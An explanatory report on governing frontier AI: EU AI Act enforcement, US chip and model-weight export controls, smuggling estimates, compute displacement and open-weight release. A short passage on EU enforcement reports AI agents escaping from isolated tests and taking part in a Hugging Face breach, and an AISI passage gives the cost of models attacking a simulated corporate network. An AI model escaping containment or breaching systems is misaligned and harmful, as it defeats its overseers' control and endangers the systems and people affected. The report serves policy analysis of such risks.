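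A foreign developer must appoint an authorized representative in the EU, in writing, before placing a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it believes the developer is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the Office why. Developers of open-source models don't need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects developers to have made this appointment. His own firm represents foreign developers, so he knows the process well and profits from the duty. A representative can be a small service company, in which case the Office has a contact in the EU but very few assets it could seize.

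### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

The European Commission, which runs the AI Office, gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself if the documents are inadequate, and order a developer to reduce risks. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so €15 million is the maximum for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The harshest measure is removal from the market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

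By late November the Commission had announced only requests for information. Mätzler dates the first to August 24 and Mondaq to August 29. Apart from the requests about training data, the Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The requests also went to Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

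On November 6 the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about agents that had escaped from tests. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She added that developers sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

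Like the American states, the Commission mostly knows what developers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask EU leaders to follow the questions with evaluations, fines and market removal where necessary. They also want the EU to be able to check developers' claims, including claims about compute. That would take more staff. The AI Office has about 125, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says this is nowhere near enough.

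### Models that never reach the European market

The main model in the Hugging Face breach was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Benifei and three other lawmakers say this leaves Europeans "unprotected". The Commission's spokesman replied that the Act can be enforced "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

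The text of Article 2 seems to support the lawmakers, at least on the research model. It does bring "testing in real world conditions" back under the Act, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data, which doesn't obviously cover agents that break out of an isolated test. The Commission has a stronger case on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale when it took part in the breach. A developer's duty to manage the risks of a marketed model doesn't obviously lapse whenever its staff run a new test on it.

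*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies can't assume a model is out of scope just because they keep it in-house. The Act's preamble gives this some support, since it excuses a model used purely internally only if that use isn't essential to providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. Using an unreleased model to write code or generate training data for a developer's next product may count as essential, but no court has decided the point. California's law is clearer here, since it requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

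A developer with no European customers has no duties as a model provider under the EU AI Act, whatever its models do. If its agents broke into a hospital's computers in Ghent, Belgian prosecutors could investigate a hacking offense, but they would need help from the developer's own country, and the AI Office would have no role.

### Services withheld, services blocked and fines unpaid

Companies sometimes keep a product out of Europe while selling it elsewhere. In 2024 Meta withheld its new models that handle images as well as text, and blamed the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Apple announced a delay to its AI features for iPhones the same year, and European users got them in April 2025. Meta was concerned about data protection law and Apple about competition law, not the AI Act. Outsiders have trouble telling whether such a delay reflects a real legal difficulty or a wish to put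 pressure on regulators.

Authorities have also shut services out. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy and restored it four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. The authority acted against DeepSeek in January 2025, after the Chinese developer said it did not operate in Italy and European law did not apply to it. OpenAI had negotiated because it wanted Italian users, but a regulator has little to negotiate about with a company that denies its authority.

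Fines are also hard to enforce abroad. Several European data protection authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no office in the EU. When the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024, Clearview called the decision unenforceable, and the authority said it would examine whether the company's directors were personally liable. An AI Act fine against a developer with no European assets could be just as hard to collect.

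A regulator can instead turn to the companies that connect developers with the public. On December 2, 2026, the EU banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The same day, the Commission sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta about such apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). These companies earn a lot in Europe, while the apps' makers may have no presence there. However, an app's website can stay online after a store removes the app.

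### Controlling the export of a model

The US government has tried to control where models are sent rather than who may sell them at home. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, best known for its chip licenses, also created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that exporting these weights to any country would have required a license unless an exception applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have reviewed applications with a presumption of approval for 18 allies and partners, including France, Japan and Taiwan, and a presumption of denial for almost everywhere else.

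A foreign direct product rule extended the control to models that foreign companies trained abroad. The rule treated a data center as a factory and its chips as the factory's equipment. A model trained in Malaysia on controlled Nvidia chips was therefore a foreign product of American technology, much like a chip from TSMC's factories. The control also covered modified foreign versions, such as those given further training.

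| Hypothetical transfer of a closed model above the threshold | Result under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| An American developer gives a copy to a French company for use in Paris | A license exception applies if the parties meet its conditions |
| The same developer gives a copy to a Brazilian bank | License needed, with a presumption of denial |
| A Malaysian company trains a model on Nvidia chips and sends a copy to a company in Indonesia | License needed, with a presumption of denial |
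| The American developer sells the Brazilian bank API access from Virginia | Outside the control, because the weights don't move |
| A developer publishes its weights | Outside the control, which covered only closed weights |

The control would also have affected rented chips. A Chinese company could still have trained a model above 10^26 operations in Malaysia, but it would have needed a license to take the weights home. National Law Review notes that when the Bureau dropped the plan in 2025, it also said it would not enforce restrictions on models that would have curbed chip rentals to China. The November 2026 rule covers much smaller customers.

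American AI companies and allied governments objected to the plan from the start, and the companies argued that it would weaken American competitiveness. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Bureau announced that it would not enforce the plan. It said the plan would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". That complaint was mostly about chips, but the control on models, 4E091, sorted countries in a similar way. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes a statement in the November 2026 rule that the plan "has never been enforced". That rule replaced some of the chip controls but removed 4E091 without a substitute.

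Not much was lost at the time, because very few models had passed 10^26 operations and a license requirement would not stop theft. The control would matter more as the number of such models grows.

### A control aimed at one company

The government soon showed that it could control particular models without 4E091. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, he required a license for Anthropic to export either model to any destination or to any foreign person, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement included "deemed exports", meaning releases of controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States.

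The letter was much broader than the abandoned rule. It had no compute threshold or exception for allies, and it affected people who only used the models through an API. This is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's long-standing advice on rented computing power, since API customers don't receive the model, just as cloud customers don't receive the chips. Anthropic complied, so no court considered the question. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions without explaining them.

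The US order also affected European oversight. The New Indian Express reports that the EU took months to test Mythos after the order, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. The Commission has the legal power to evaluate models, but the US government could delay its access to them.

### Customers and suppliers as sources of power

| | Market access | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|
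| Who has it | Any government whose customers developers want, above all the EU | The United States, and to a lesser extent the Netherlands and Taiwan |
| What it can achieve | Disclosure, testing, changes to a product | Denial of chips, rented computing power or models |
| How a foreign company escapes | By not selling there | By finding chips or models made without the controlled technology |
| Who bears the cost of a cut-off | The developer, and customers at home | The foreign buyer, and suppliers at home |

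The EU's market power over a developer depends on how much the developer would lose by leaving the EU. Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, so the largest possible fine is €300 million. If it earns €2 billion a year in the EU, it will probably follow the rules and pay a fine if it has to. If it earns €50 million there, leaving may be cheaper than risking a fine. The EU's market power would also shrink if developers came to profit mainly from using their best models themselves, since they could then keep those models off the market.

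Foreign competition weakens the US government's power over chips, because it has less to withhold once other countries can make good ones. Competition in models strengthens the EU's power, because the EU can ban one supplier while its businesses switch to another. The EU would also gain new developers to regulate, since a Chinese company that trained a model on Chinese chips would still come under the AI Act if it sold the model in Germany.

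American control over advanced chips will probably last for years, because ASML and TSMC are so hard to replace. But each time the US uses that control, other governments have a stronger reason to pay for substitutes. The EU's power may last longer but is harder to use now, because most of the developers it would punish are American. President Trump opposes AI regulation, and earlier EU investigations of American technology companies have angered his government. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that Brussels renewed its push for global rules after Trump's party lost control of Congress in November 2026.

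### Countries subject to both

Brazil's government has no vote on the European and US decisions that affect Brazilian AI companies. A Brazilian company that wants to sell its own model in Europe has to appoint a representative there, document the model and publish a summary of its training data. It also needs a US license to import advanced chips, but not to rent them from an American cloud company. If it builds its products on an American model, the US government could cut off its access with a single letter.

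The European rules are easier for such a company to accept than the American chip rules. It can avoid the European rules by giving up European customers, a French competitor has the same duties, and it can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. The American rules exempt companies headquartered in the United States, and foreign companies have few ways to challenge them. Brazilians may also benefit from the European rules, because anyone can read the training summaries that developers publish for free. However, developers send incident reports to the AI Office, not to Brazil.

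A country may get little warning before it loses access to a model, as India's case shows. Anthropic was discussing access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model, with a few Indian organizations when the June order arrived, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. Indian users lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else.

American pressure can also change a country's own rules. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department may use import restrictions or Entity List designations against countries that tolerate evasion. It also reports that Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their GPU imports and power use. Malaysia could then use this information for its own purposes, whatever its reason for collecting it.

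Malaysia and Indonesia have some market power too. In January 2026 both blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, after people used it to make sexualized images of real women and children, and restored access within weeks. The European Commission opened a formal investigation the same month under a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A block is quick and needs few specialists. Getting a foreign developer to explain how it tests unreleased models is much harder, and Malaysia's market is probably too small for the threat of a block to persuade one.

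## Where activity moves when one layer is regulated

Displacement is the movement of activity from a regulated layer, provider or country to a less regulated one. A company that loses access at one layer usually still wants what it was seeking. The United States banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Since then, Chinese developers have rented such chips abroad, obtained smuggled ones and used more Chinese-made ones. American rivals also accuse them of training models on the outputs of American models.

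### The price of the nearest substitute

A rule on one layer makes activity there harder through paperwork, delay or refusal. Customers then look at the nearest substitute and its drawbacks, including the chance of a penalty if it is illegal.

Suppose a training run costs $90 million on rented chips, roughly the earlier figure for 10^26 operations. If a new rule adds $2 million of paperwork and moving to a foreign provider would add $10 million, the developer stays. If the rule instead makes its provider refuse the job, the developer moves and pays the extra $10 million. If the only substitute costs $300 million, the developer will probably train a smaller model or wait.

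| The activity moves to | Example | How close the substitute is |
|---|---|---|
| Another provider | A customer that Amazon refuses rents from a smaller cloud company | Very close, since the chips are the same |
| Another country | A Shanghai company uses chips in Indonesia | Close, since data travels easily |
| Another layer | A developer short of chips trains its model on a rival model's answers | Partial, since it still needs chips and a rival worth copying |
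| Another technology | A company buys Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's | Distant at first, but improving |

One customer can make several of these moves at once. A Chinese company that rents chips in Indonesia because it can't buy them for use in China has moved its computing to another country and from the chip layer to the cloud layer.

Some activity moves for reasons other than the rule. The United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. China then restricted H20 imports, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Some Chinese demand for domestic chips therefore comes from China's own policy and would exist even without US controls.

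### Renting abroad

Until the November 2026 rule, most companies believed that renting banned chips outside China was legal. The best-documented case is INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found INF Tech was using about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips run by a company in Jakarta.

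PC Gamer reports on a Wall Street Journal investigation that claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia chips were resold. By its account, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker. Inspur, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist since 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent. Aivres then sold 32 racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million. PC Gamer says the chips ended up in China, but the other accounts say they stayed in Indonesia and INF Tech used them remotely. The difference matters because shipping them to China without a license would plainly have broken US rules.

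Thirty-two racks of 72 chips each hold 2,304 chips, about seven times the number that now triggers a license. Indosat bought them only after it had found its Chinese customer, according to *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish article in Telepolis. This is a clear case of displacement, since the Indonesian order existed because of Chinese demand. It also cost little extra, as the price works out at $3.1 million a rack, close to the $3 million that analysts usually quote.

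The Shenzhen University case is better known than its size deserves. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the university, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud. Reuters found this in Chinese procurement documents. The contract it reported in 2024 was for about $28,000, enough to rent eight chips for a month at $5 per chip-hour. The case shows that nobody was checking, but we can learn very little from it about how much computing power Chinese organizations were getting this way.

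Larger companies probably account for most of it. Telepolis relays press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's parent, trained their Qwen and Doubao models on Nvidia chips in rented data centers in Southeast Asia. The amounts are unknown.

Heim and Egan warned in December 2023 that a blanket US ban on renting computing power to China would push demand toward less regulated countries and give China another reason to build its own industry. Controls on chips alone were enough to start pushing demand to those countries. The two were already surprised that Singapore accounted for 15% of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2023, but Nvidia has since explained that this figure reflects where customers are billed, and most of the chips went elsewhere.

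### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smuggled chips cost more than rented ones, but no cloud provider can switch them off. Estimates of how many enter China have risen quickly. CNAS (2023), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would enter that year. CNAS (2025) put the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Part of the evidence came from a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock sellers claimed implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

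Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate covers chip smuggling through the end of 2025. It measures chips in H100 equivalents, so a newer, faster chip counts as more than one. Epoch AI estimated this quantity in two ways.

Epoch AI estimated how many chips have been smuggled into China. It started with public allegations from indictments and press investigations, which added up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It then lowered the total to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The resulting median estimate was about 530,000.

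The second estimate starts with sales inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), then added an allowance for chips that never pass through a reseller. The median result was about 700,000 chips.

The estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists catch. If 150,000 of the alleged chips really reached China, the true total is about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, and Epoch AI used 25% as its median, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

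| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as Epoch AI reports it | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diverted chips | To end of 2025 | 530,000 H100 equivalents | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale in China | To end of 2025 | 700,000 H100 equivalents | 230,000–2.3 million |
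| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker support than it looks, because they partly rely on the same source. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started its estimate from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's resale model also uses CNAS's work. Epoch AI then combined its own two estimates by averaging random draws from each, which makes the range too narrow if both are wrong in the same direction.

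Very little of this has been through a court. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of the alleged total. US prosecutors charged employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, over the sale of $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, but the indictment says explicitly that $510 million worth reached China. Epoch AI mentions a plea deal in only one of its cases, which involved 1,776 H100s, less than 1% of the total.

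Trade statistics are another way to check for chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it could also have innocent causes. For example, customs offices often record where goods were made, so a server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's as an export to Hong Kong.

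The restriction on H20 chip sales to China is the closest thing to an experiment on where activity moves. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, while the restriction applied. Epoch AI says that lifting it seemed to reduce demand on the gray market, as expected if restricting legal sales pushes buyers to smugglers. However, buyers also wanted the newer B200, which was illegal throughout.

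### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, rented Chinese companies computing power from chips in Southeast Asia. US authorities also suspect it of sending chips on to China, which would be a crime.

The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) dates the Commerce Department's investigation to 2024. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. After an on-site check that month, the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. The statement announces no charges against Megaspeed and refers to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

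On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion (*Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*, The Straits Times). No authority has publicly found that Megaspeed diverted chips.

The remaining claims are allegations. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at its sites. The roughly 50,000 missing GPUs might be in China, but they might also have been in a warehouse, in transit or at a site Nvidia hadn't visited. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

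A *New York Times* report claims that a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the no-sell listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia replied that it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays another *Times* report, about the Commerce Department's own investigation. The government's statement instead presents the Justice Department's takeover as the normal next step.

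The companies deny wrongdoing, and Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* reports that Nvidia's internal review in December 2025 found no evidence of diversion. That review carries less weight since November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Nvidia reinstated him two weeks later.

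Alibaba, reportedly Megaspeed's largest customer, owns Apex, another of the listed companies. Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist* quotes Alibaba calling Apex's listing "erroneous" and denying that Apex ever diverted controlled chips.

About seventeen months passed between Nvidia's decision to stop selling and the Entity List designation, which is too slow for a chip rule that depends on cutting off the next shipment.

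### Chinese chips

The other substitute is a chip that the United States doesn't control. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese hardware is catching up on paper, but that controls on chipmaking equipment make it expensive to mass-produce and its software is unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and to use Chinese ones, despite the drawbacks, when Western chips aren't available.

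The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, run into technical trouble and gone back to Nvidia's for training. DeepSeek kept the Huawei chips for inference, or running models. Inference seems easier to move than training, and it is also the larger job.

Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the previous year's number. A 910C has about three quarters of an H100's computing power. If Huawei meets that target, it will make the equivalent of some 450,000 H100s in one year, compared with the 660,000 that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled over all the years to 2025. A buyer who switches to Huawei is beyond the reach of American chip rules for good, while a buyer of smuggled Nvidia chips still depends on further shipments.

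### From chips to answers

A developer with too few chips can avoid some of the work by training on the answers of a better model. In the February 2026 accusation described earlier, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek that month in a memo to the House committee on competition with China. Google also reported an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning with more than 100,000 prompts, and said such attempts came from companies and researchers around the world.

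The three Chinese companies did not immediately answer reporters' questions about Anthropic's claims. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier version of the charge in material published with its *Nature* paper in September 2025. It said it hadn't deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, though the web pages it collected contained some text written by OpenAI's models. That is plausible for any developer that trains on the open web, but outsiders can't check DeepSeek's explanation or Anthropic's account.

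At the earlier price of seven cents a request, 150,000 requests would cost about $10,000, and 13 million would cost about $900,000. A team might send 150,000 requests just to test Claude thoroughly, but testing is a much less plausible explanation for 13 million.

Even the full 16 million exchanges can't replace much pre-training. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per answer, they come to 16 billion tokens, while DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. Answers are useful mostly in the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason, write code or use tools. Anthropic concludes that limits on chips also limit distillation, because a developer copying another model still has to train its own. Anthropic has long supported export controls, but the token counts support its conclusion.

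It's doubtful how much of this is displacement at all. Copying a leader is cheaper than catching up independently, whether or not chips are scarce, and Google's account suggests that developers with no chip problem do it too. Where chip controls do push developers in this direction, they push them toward a layer where the provider can read every request. (A developer that downloads an open-weight model instead sends no requests.)

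### Spreading work over providers and sites

A cloud customer can divide its work among several providers so that each one sees only part of it. Banks have the same problem with customers who break up deposits to stay under the reporting limit, a practice called structuring. Heim and Egan proposed that providers share information about customers approaching the threshold, using an encryption technique that reveals only the customers they have in common. They also wanted twice-yearly figures on how much computing each region rents. A rise in small rentals by Chinese customers could mean structuring, or that companies were sending small jobs abroad to free their own chips for training. No public data show how common either is.

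Dividing one training run among distant sites is harder than dividing a budget, because the chips have to keep combining their results and links between sites are much slower than cables inside a building. Google has trained models across several data centers since at least the first Gemini in 2023, using its own fast network. Training this way hardly affects oversight, because one company still runs everything and the November rule counts linked sites together.

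Training over the ordinary internet, on machines that belong to different owners, would be a bigger problem for a regulator. Two published runs show the scale so far, using the formula of 6 operations per weight per token:

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Training compute | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | About 1,700 times smaller |
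| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | About 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 210 times smaller |

Covenant-72B was among the largest internet training runs when it came out. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that internet training was about a thousand times smaller than frontier training but growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink 4-fold a year and close in about five years. Growth from a tiny base rarely stays that fast for that long, so closing the gap will probably take longer. If it does close, a rule that assumes one large customer training in one large building could be out of date.

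### Does displacement defeat the rule?

If the substitute were as good and as cheap as the original, a rule would only move the activity. Foreign rental came close to being such a substitute before November 2026. Smuggling did not come close, and the markup on smuggled chips roughly measures what the controls cost Chinese buyers. In two of Epoch AI's cases, chips with a list price of $180 million sold for $230 million, a 28% markup, and chips worth $50 million sold for $103 million, a 106% markup.

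Those markups translate into delays. A developer with a fixed chip budget that pays 28% more gets 1/1.28 as much computing power, and one that pays 106% more gets about half. Training compute for notable models has been doubling about every six months, so the developer falls behind by about two months in the first case and about six in the second. This crude calculation ignores other data center costs and assumes that a buyer can get as many chips as it can pay for.

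Quantity may matter more than price. If 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents were a third of China's total, China had about 2 million at the end of 2025, which is less than a tenth of the world's supply and not much more than OpenAI alone was using. This suggests the controls had some effect, though smaller budgets may explain some of the gap, and the total excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Moving computing abroad also takes time. In the Indonesian deal, someone had to find a foreign buyer, arrange the financing and install 32 racks before INF Tech could start.

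A rule can also move activity to a place where it is easier to see. Offshore rental could do this, since a data center in Johor keeps billing records, while a smuggler's customer in Shenzhen doesn't share its records with anyone. But this helps a regulator only if someone at the data center has a duty to report. Because no rule required anyone to look, it was journalists who found both INF Tech and Shenzhen University. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China is using computing power without customer checks.

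The November rule creates a test, because it closes the cheapest substitute and leaves the others open. Several kinds of evidence would show what happened next:

- The price of smuggled chips. If it rises after existing rental customers lose access in February 2027, the rule is imposing a cost. If it stays flat, buyers have probably found another substitute.
- Huawei's sales and the chips that Chinese developers report training on. A flat smuggling price together with rising Chinese chip sales would mean that demand had moved to another technology, beyond the reach of US rules.
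- The training compute of new Chinese models. A widening gap with American ones would point to delay, as long as analysts allow for better algorithms, which can hide a shortage of chips.
- License applications. Many applications from data centers in Malaysia would mean that the rule had brought rentals into view even where the Bureau approved them. Very few could mean that the business had stopped, or that operators were taking their chances.

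The share of smuggling that goes unnoticed will stay uncertain even then, because a year with few indictments could mean that smugglers have given up or that they have become better at avoiding detection. Routine location checks on a random sample of exported chips would help more than better price data, because they would provide an estimate of how many chips are missing that didn't depend on anyone being caught.

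## What open-weight release removes

Most of the controls described so far work because a company still holds something its customer needs, such as the next shipment of chips or a running model. A developer that publishes its weights gives up that control. Anyone can download the weights, change them and run them on their own machines, and the developer can't get the copies back.

Developers who publish a model's weights may still withhold its training data and code. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* describes a spectrum from closed models such as Claude to open-source models whose developers disclose all three. DeepSeek's models fall in between. Outsiders get the finished model but can't check what DeepSeek trained it on.

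### The four layers before and after release

| Layer | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export licenses affect who can train a large model | They still affect who can train the next model or serve millions of users, but hardly affect someone running one copy |
| Cloud | The provider sees a large training run and can refuse it | A small customer running a copy looks like any other, and an owner of a server doesn't need a provider |
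| Developer | It can test the model, fix it, delay it or abandon it | It controls only its future versions |
| Model API | The provider reads each request and can close accounts | A provider sees only the users who choose to go through one |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), it lists the options that developers permanently lose when they release a model's weights, including monitoring, improving safeguards as people find weaknesses, and withdrawing the model. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours and bring it back with a new classifier, but users of an open model can choose not to install one.

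Model APIs remain after open-weight release, because many people would rather pay a host to run an open model than buy a server. Epoch AI, for example, tested Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks, an American host. Such a host can watch for misuse, as Anthropic does, but a criminal who expects this can run the model on their own hardware.

### What it takes to run a copy

A model has to fit into its chips' memory to run at a useful speed. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, but users can round the weights to 4 bits, usually with a small loss of quality. Four bits is half a byte, so:

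memory needed = number of weights × 0.5 bytes

- A model with 70 billion weights needs about 35 gigabytes (GB). One Nvidia H100 has 80 GB, and two high-end gaming cards of 24 GB each would also do.
- A model with one trillion weights needs about 500 GB. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB.
- Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Govrin, in *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*. It needs about 1,400 GB, or three such servers.

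These are minimum figures, since the chips also need memory for the text they are processing.

Regulators are very unlikely to notice a machine this small. An eight-chip server draws about as much power as four electric ovens and doesn't need a building of its own. Eight H100s have about 1% of the computing power that triggers a license under the November 2026 rule. Renting them costs about $7,500 a month at $1.30 per chip-hour, so no proposed customer check would apply. Workload classification would at best show that someone was running a model, which is legal, but not which model or why.

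Chip and cloud rules still affect anyone who needs a model at scale, such as a company with millions of users, but a hacker may not need scale. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens to attack a simulated corporate network. It estimated that one full attempt would cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' own prices. A thousand attempts would cost about $46,000 with GLM-5.2 and $1,200 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Sastry and colleagues accept that small-scale uses of compute that pose major risks will probably need other kinds of governance.

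The hardware needed to reach a given level of performance also gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, as of August 2025, models that fit on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year or less.

### How far open models trail closed ones

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
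| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, for models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's general figures come from its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The four-month lag in May corresponded to 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

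AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. In the simulated network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. It also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it didn't try hard to bring out their full abilities.

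Other measurements of the gap are no more precise. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to public tests. The post also warns that testers often run open models through outside hosts to keep private questions secret, and a host that runs a model badly makes the gap look bigger. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, adds that the standard tests use simple setups, without the programming tools that developers train their models to use.

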